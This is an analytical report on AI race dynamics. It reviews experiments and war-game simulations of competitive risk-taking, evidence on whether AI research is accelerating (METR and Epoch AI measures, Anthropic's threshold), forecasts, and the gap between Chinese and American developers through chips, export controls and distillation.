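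The copier that opens with Safe succeeds at 90% partly because of how the game penalizes risk. Against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind for the whole race and never faces a setback, so second place is the safe position. In the economic models, a catastrophe at one developer ruins the others too. The experiment cannot show whether sharing that danger would make people more careful, or make them give up on caution because a rival could ruin them anyway.

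It also has no group of players without a rival, so it can show how people respond to what a competitor does, but not that having a competitor makes them take more risks.

Two-player races leave out the fact that more than two developers compete at the real frontier. Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original researchers, ran the game with three to five players, but all of them were AI models. Adding players had no consistent effect. AI models also don't look like good substitutes for people. In two-player races, their rate of Unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but the pattern reversed when its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk.

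### Contests with more rivals

Older experiments did vary the amount of competition. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 Norwegian students play a 15-round contest. In each round, players started with 100 units and could bet any part of them in a lottery with a one-in-five chance of winning. Whoever ended with the most units won a cash prize, and the rest got nothing. The best plan was to bet nothing. In a group of four, if the other three players all gambled, the one who didn't would win whenever all three lost, which is 51% of the time.

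Most students gambled anyway. The average bet was 17.8 units with two players and 36.7 with four. The average exceeded 50 when groups of four also learned how many units each round's winner had finished with, and about nine in ten players in those groups bet in the first round. The more units the winner had finished with, the more the other players bet in the next round. If companies react in the same way, a rival's well-publicized success could encourage them to take risks that make no commercial sense.

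Results from other contests are more mixed. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared groups of two and eight. People were especially inclined to take risks when there were more players and small differences in performance also counted for more. Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that people made slightly more cautious choices after competing, but the difference wasn't significant. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) finds that people seem to enjoy risk for its own sake, and that paying them by contest may even reduce that enjoyment. Competition alone therefore doesn't reliably make people reckless. The number of rivals, what players learn about the winner and how much the prize depends on small differences in performance all seem to matter.

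### Do laggards gamble or give up?

In patent-race experiments, players who fall behind often try less hard. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) had pairs choose between no research, a little and a lot in each round, with more research costing more. Tied players put in the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) found that one player usually became an entrenched leader in repeated races. But in an earlier experiment by Zizzo, *Racing with Uncertainty*, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

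This looks like the opposite of what Fernández Domingos and Han report, but their players did not have to spend money to go faster. Unsafe development earned more in every round and carried a penalty only if the player went on to win or tie. Kassab and Xie's followers had to spend money to catch up and could lose all of it. A trailing AI developer can either spend more or cut safety work. Matching the leader's compute costs billions of dollars, while cutting a month of testing has little immediate downside. It could therefore give up on outspending the leader and still be tempted to save time on safety.

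### Role-playing the race

Role-play games can include spies, treaties and wars, which a game with two buttons cannot. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI that was designed to explore plausible futures and educate its players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 later games, which took almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024.

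Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, in secret if it likes. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

Several patterns recurred:

- Companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until the end.
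- Teams often stole AI secrets from each other, and leaders who hadn't secured their systems could lose their advantage late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. Some games ended in military conflict, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons.
- In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories. Losing chip supplies slowed AI development but did not stop it.
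- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team broke it.

No team that reached the most advanced AI delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The players knew of the danger. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But teams had victory conditions to meet, often on the last turn, and their decisions had no real consequences for them.

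Games went better when governments cooperated early, built trust and agreed on ways to check each other's compliance. Pausing development before reaching AGI also helped, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a pause may be less realistic.

The rules produced some of these patterns. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and they set AI progress to run faster than they expected in reality. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or cheat, which raised the possibility of cheating with every team. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they co-wrote the study largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Governments can use the results to test their plans against ways a race could go wrong, but the results do not show how likely those outcomes are.

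Most players also came from Europe and North America, so the finding that those playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act. The game may be more useful for showing how a government could misread its opponent. The side in second place tended to see the leader's success as a threat to its own survival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a safe outcome often requires a prior agreement to respect each country's autonomy.

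In all these simulations, one person or a small team decides within minutes. Company boards and governments take longer, consult lawyers and experts, and answer to shareholders or voters. They also have far more to lose. A board with computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars could be more careful than a volunteer playing for £2, or less able to slow down.

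## Whether AI progress is speeding up, and whether rivalry is the cause

Economic models predict that rivals go faster than they would if they worked together, and volunteers in simulated races respond to each other's moves. But showing that rivalry is speeding up real AI development requires separate evidence that the measured abilities of AI models are rising faster than before, that research itself is going faster, and that competition is the reason. AI models could improve faster simply because companies bought more chips, and research could speed up in a company with no rivals.

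### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and ran AI models on the same ones. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

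The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Steady doubling is fast progress, but progress is speeding up only if the doubling time shortens. METR's previous plot showed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The change from 4 months to 3.6 is small, and METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

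METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it needed new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. But a single trend line joining earlier results on the original tasks to later results on the new ones would mix improvement in the models with the change of tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months after March 2025 is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slower than METR's own figure, but the change of tasks could account for the entire difference.

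The human times for the new tasks are also partly estimates. If those estimates were double the true times, every horizon on the new set would be doubled too, and the joined line would show 3.6 months of progress that never happened. The new tasks are more open-ended, so a model may fail them for reasons other than length. Aligning the two sets would require results from the same models on both.

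Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### One scale for many tests

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that were not all run on the same tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

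The group explains the statistics behind a similar index for mathematics in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

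According to Epoch AI, the best score on the main index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for older types of model. OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering, that month. The rise has been steady since then, so by this measure progress sped up once and then stayed at the new pace.

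The November scores were above that line. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against the previous record of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later, so the jump was not limited to one company.

Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and Epoch AI's scores for existing models can change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than in November. That revision is more than half the size of the November jump, so comparing scores from different editions of the index is unreliable.

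Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is accelerating without a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. A rise from 169 to 174, for example, may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 135. The measures can still be useful, but "twice as fast" always means twice as fast on a particular scale.

In April, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted the rest. Progress had sped up on three measures, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside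 tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies use such checks in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress may have been slower where success is harder to define. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

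### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

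METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

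Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up is measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule out this explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

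Up to this point, the assessment measures how fast models improve, not how fast people do research. METR links the two by judging what caused the speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions affected its findings and publish its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. But METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations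 and left researchers at both organizations uncertain, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

### More code and more agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much work AI does for their researchers. These figures are easier to collect than measures of progress but harder to interpret.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimates what that does for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

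researcher output = 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the old level

Other assumptions about how far coding can replace other work barely change the result, but longer AI-written code would reduce the gain. A rough figure from an early METR experiment is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If that is right, the gain falls to about twofold in a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code.

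If a company's researchers each produce 2.83 times as much, the company's progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, the company would progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). To double its pace through labour alone, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

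OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change in working habits. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every day worked by a person. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Fortune (2026) reported it as three days of "research output". Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but had far more compute available. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag these measures. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

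People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In METR's experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR began a new experiment that August but decided that its data were unreliable, mainly because many developers would not take part if they had to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their refusal suggests that the tools have become more useful, but it also leaves the people who benefit most from AI out of the comparison. In a later survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3.

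### Anthropic's threshold and the temptation to look fast

METR also examined Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

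METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its spring review of Anthropic's February report, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

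Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Either basis is enough under its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

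The figures are consistent with both views. According to Kwa, Anthropic was asking in April whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace. If AI caused 80% of METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is less than a doubling, but the margin of error extends well above two.

Developers have reasons to appear fast, because customers, recruits and investors prefer the company that seems to be ahead. METR's finding came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached a goal it had set a year earlier, an "automated research intern". But a high figure can also trigger a company's safety commitments and attract regulators. Companies do not always make their progress look faster than it is, and Anthropic's wording in August made its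 progress look slower.

METR's independence helps here, but only partly. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

### Forecasts built on the new estimate

METR's report immediately led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect one to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also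 give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group treats METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group calls METR's report the main reason for revising its forecast, so the forecast does not independently confirm METR's finding. Applying the same 80% share to the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives an AI-caused speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

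The forecasters' simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They now put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their own *AI 2027* scenario. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured abilities had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.

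Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks by comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A projection for September 1 gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He finds this 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares similar models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected between June and October.

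The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so at 50% success their horizon would be hours, not minutes. The agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in *inference*, the running of finished models. Naam acknowledges the objection that staff may also ask for things no system could do. His comparison is still a strong reason not to read a 27-hour benchmark result as three days of unsupervised office work. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, since Anthropic has not published comparable data.

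In August, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would be enough.

### Whether rivalry is the cause

Better methods are the most likely explanation for the acceleration that began in late 2024, since it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and compute per answer, because companies began using more of both at about the same time. METR's main explanation for the acceleration in 2026 is help from AI. By Kwa's figures, compute has been tripling every year. That sustains progress, but would accelerate it only if compute began growing faster.

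Rivalry could still be why companies buy the chips, search for new methods and set thousands of agents to work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes one possible route, in which higher revenue pays for more compute. Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But a company without rivals could also spend its revenue on compute. Competition also lowers prices, as Todd notes, which leaves each company less to spend.

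The timing doesn't obviously point to rivalry either. Developers were already competing hard before October 2025, so competition explains a change of pace only if it became fiercer or if new tools let companies do research faster under the same pressure. The field was close by this autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's best model had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, just behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. The race models predict that developers will move very fast in such conditions, but the field could also be close because the same methods spread to everyone.

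Rivalry also slows research in one respect. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers, who must now discover the same things themselves. The redactions show that Anthropic takes the competition seriously, but they don't show that competition speeds up the industry as a whole.

To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to compare a developer's pace under strong and weak competition while its compute, methods and AI tools stayed the same. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Epoch AI compared types of model, so neither made that comparison. Gan's model quantifies rivalry, but he chose the strength of the contest to produce the pace he assumed. The Norwegian contest experiment varied the number of rivals, but it measured students' bets. Comparing American developers with Chinese ones, which are some months behind, would not separate the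 effect of rivalry from the effects of chip access and copied methods.

An unexpected interruption at one company might help show whether rivalry speeds up AI progress. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks this summer after a security incident. If its rivals had then put less compute into research than their earlier trend predicted, that would suggest they had been hurrying to stay ahead of OpenAI. But the incident might have made them more cautious for reasons unrelated to competition, and two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model.

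OpenAI also kept competing during its restrictions. After it tightened security around its Astra models on August 7, their computing capacity in the training work it analyzed fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of that capacity went to other models.

The developers' own statements are the remaining evidence. In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his company had roughly doubled its pace. The economic models predict this behavior from a developer that would prefer a slower race but won't slow down alone. A company that had grown worried about its technology but saw commercial value in continuing would also be expected to act this way, with or without rivals.

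## How far Chinese developers are behind, and how the gap closes

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months on general tests. The lag is longer on very hard problems, but it disappeared on at least one coding ranking this summer. These measurements predate November 2026, when Chinese developers began to lose access to American chips and models.

### Estimates of the lag

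Epoch AI calculates the lag from its Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model that set a new record on the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

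The open-weight gap was also 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, which is longer than the four-month lag. The two figures differ because a new American record widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows gradually until a Chinese model matches that record.

The lag also varies by task. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of difficult mathematics, Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind and did relatively worse on harder problems, according to Aigazine. That result is about a year old, since the models compared were Qwen and Kimi models against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task on its own.

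Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, came close to the American leaders on a wider range of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but K3 also came third on an index run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. American developers have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so K3's July ranking does not show the size of the gap in December.

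Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These numbers do not form a single trend, since Stanford's is both the oldest and the lowest. Percentages can also make a gap look small when scores are close to the maximum. If an American model answers 95% of questions correctly and a Chinese model answers 92%, the gap is three points, but the Chinese model makes 60% more mistakes.

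All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American developers also have stronger models that they keep to themselves or share with only a few customers. In April, for example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chinese developers are therefore probably further behind in what they can build than these comparisons show.

Chinese developers may hold models back too. Anthropic wrote in *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper on competition with China, that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite trend at Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot presented K3 as an open-weight model two months after Anthropic's paper.

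### Chips

*Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to them abroad. The United States at first restricted sales to particular Chinese companies. On October 7, 2022, it introduced much broader controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, then tightened these controls in October 2023 and December 2024. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models.

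Chinese developers also found ways around the controls. One was to rent advanced chips in other countries, which American export law allowed because it covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic's policy paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Another was smuggling. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China.

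The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close the remote-access gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department then issued a rule that has required licences since November 19, to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

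If the interval between Moonshot's releases doubled from about six months to 12, its average lag would grow by about three months. A developer's newest model falls another month behind for each month without a new release. Averaged over the release cycle, this adds three months to the lag if releases are six months apart and six months if they are 12 months apart. This assumes that each new model catches up as far as the last one did, which is optimistic for a company with less compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap for Chinese models at up to nine months.

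The accounts of Moonshot and Zhipu come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who may prefer to blame Washington for delays to a model. Moonshot's estimate also applies only to a complete cut-off, and the rule allows for licences. But data centre operators in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reports. American rivals could therefore end up using some of the chips that Chinese developers lose.

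China can't yet replace these chips with its own. An analysis of company plans, cited by Anthropic, projected that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could halve without Huawei producing less, for example if its output stayed level while Nvidia's doubled. Chinese manufacturers lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced tools for printing circuits, and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

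The difference in usable compute is smaller than these percentages suggest, because China also has imported chips and chips from other domestic suppliers. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that tightening the controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for such controls, so it has an interest in choosing estimates that make the controls look effective.

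### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company can also use it to reach a competitor's results faster. It writes thousands of variations of a request aimed at one skill, such as fixing faulty code, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to create practice tasks, or to grade the weaker model's attempts so that training rewards the better ones.

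Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers that control large networks of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

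The accusations have since grown. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). By September, it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

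Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation that month in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

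The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they don't say so. Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns to a specific lab with high confidence, using technical records that outsiders can't check.

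Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them, because an exchange can be a single sentence or a long program. What happens when developers lose access is better evidence. One of The Business Times' sources says GLM-5.5's delay is partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Zhipu had been relying on distillation.

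Safeguards against unauthorized distillation come mostly from the American companies. Export controls did not cover it as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such campaigns are illegal, which suggests that the law is uncertain. For now, developers look for coordinated accounts and share their findings with each other. The security agencies advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful.

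Distillation can shorten a developer's lag but can't easily put it in the lead, because a company can copy only models it can access. American developers can lengthen the lag by limiting access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they lose sales by doing so.

### From o1 to R1

Competitors can learn from a product even if they copy none of its outputs. OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and the full version that December. It kept most of the training method secret, but other developers could see from the results that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after the early versions of o1. It published R1's parameters and described how it trained the model.

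Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, after the Soviet satellite of 1957, partly because of a reported training cost of $5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on the earlier V3 model, and the security agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a House committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Just Security concludes that engineering alone did not explain DeepSeek's efficiency. Anthropic's February evidence adds little, since DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

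R1 also shows how open weights spread an advance. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can adapt it. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight releases from the United States and China with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. At every model size, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Open weights help Chinese companies catch up, but American developers can use this work too.

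### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies other than Airbnb are also growing more interested in Chinese models, Osmonbekov reports, partly because of their low cost. A model can be months behind and still be the better buy. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how companies use AI, told Osmonbekov that GLM 5.2 and two earlier Kimi models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. A company could try every task on a Chinese model first and send the quarter it handles poorly to an American one. If all tasks cost about the same and the company noticed every failure, it would pay 45% (20% + 25%) of what it would pay for American models alone. If failures are hard to spot, the saving could disappear.

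The extent of this use is hard to measure. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies mention Chinese models in their papers, but that US patents hardly mention them. They suspect that legal review and political sensitivity keep the models out of patents. Anthropic argues that businesses still adopt open-weight Chinese models less than closed ones. Both could be right, because a company can use a Chinese model for routine work and spend most of its AI budget on American ones. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may also pay the Chinese developer nothing, so wide use doesn't necessarily fund the next model.

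### Do the controls slow China down or make it more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forces Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips and to build their own supply chain. Their work on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others, is a plausible example. Standard attention requires roughly four times as much computation when the text doubles in length. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found methods that cut this computation about tenfold by concentrating on the most relevant pieces. He thinks they developed these methods because they had less compute, while American labs initially just used more of it.

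To look for a broader pattern, Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied code repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing software, in the weeks around the three rounds of export controls and the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip-making. Copying of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week in the Chinese group, or one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also published more papers on efficiency relative to American researchers.

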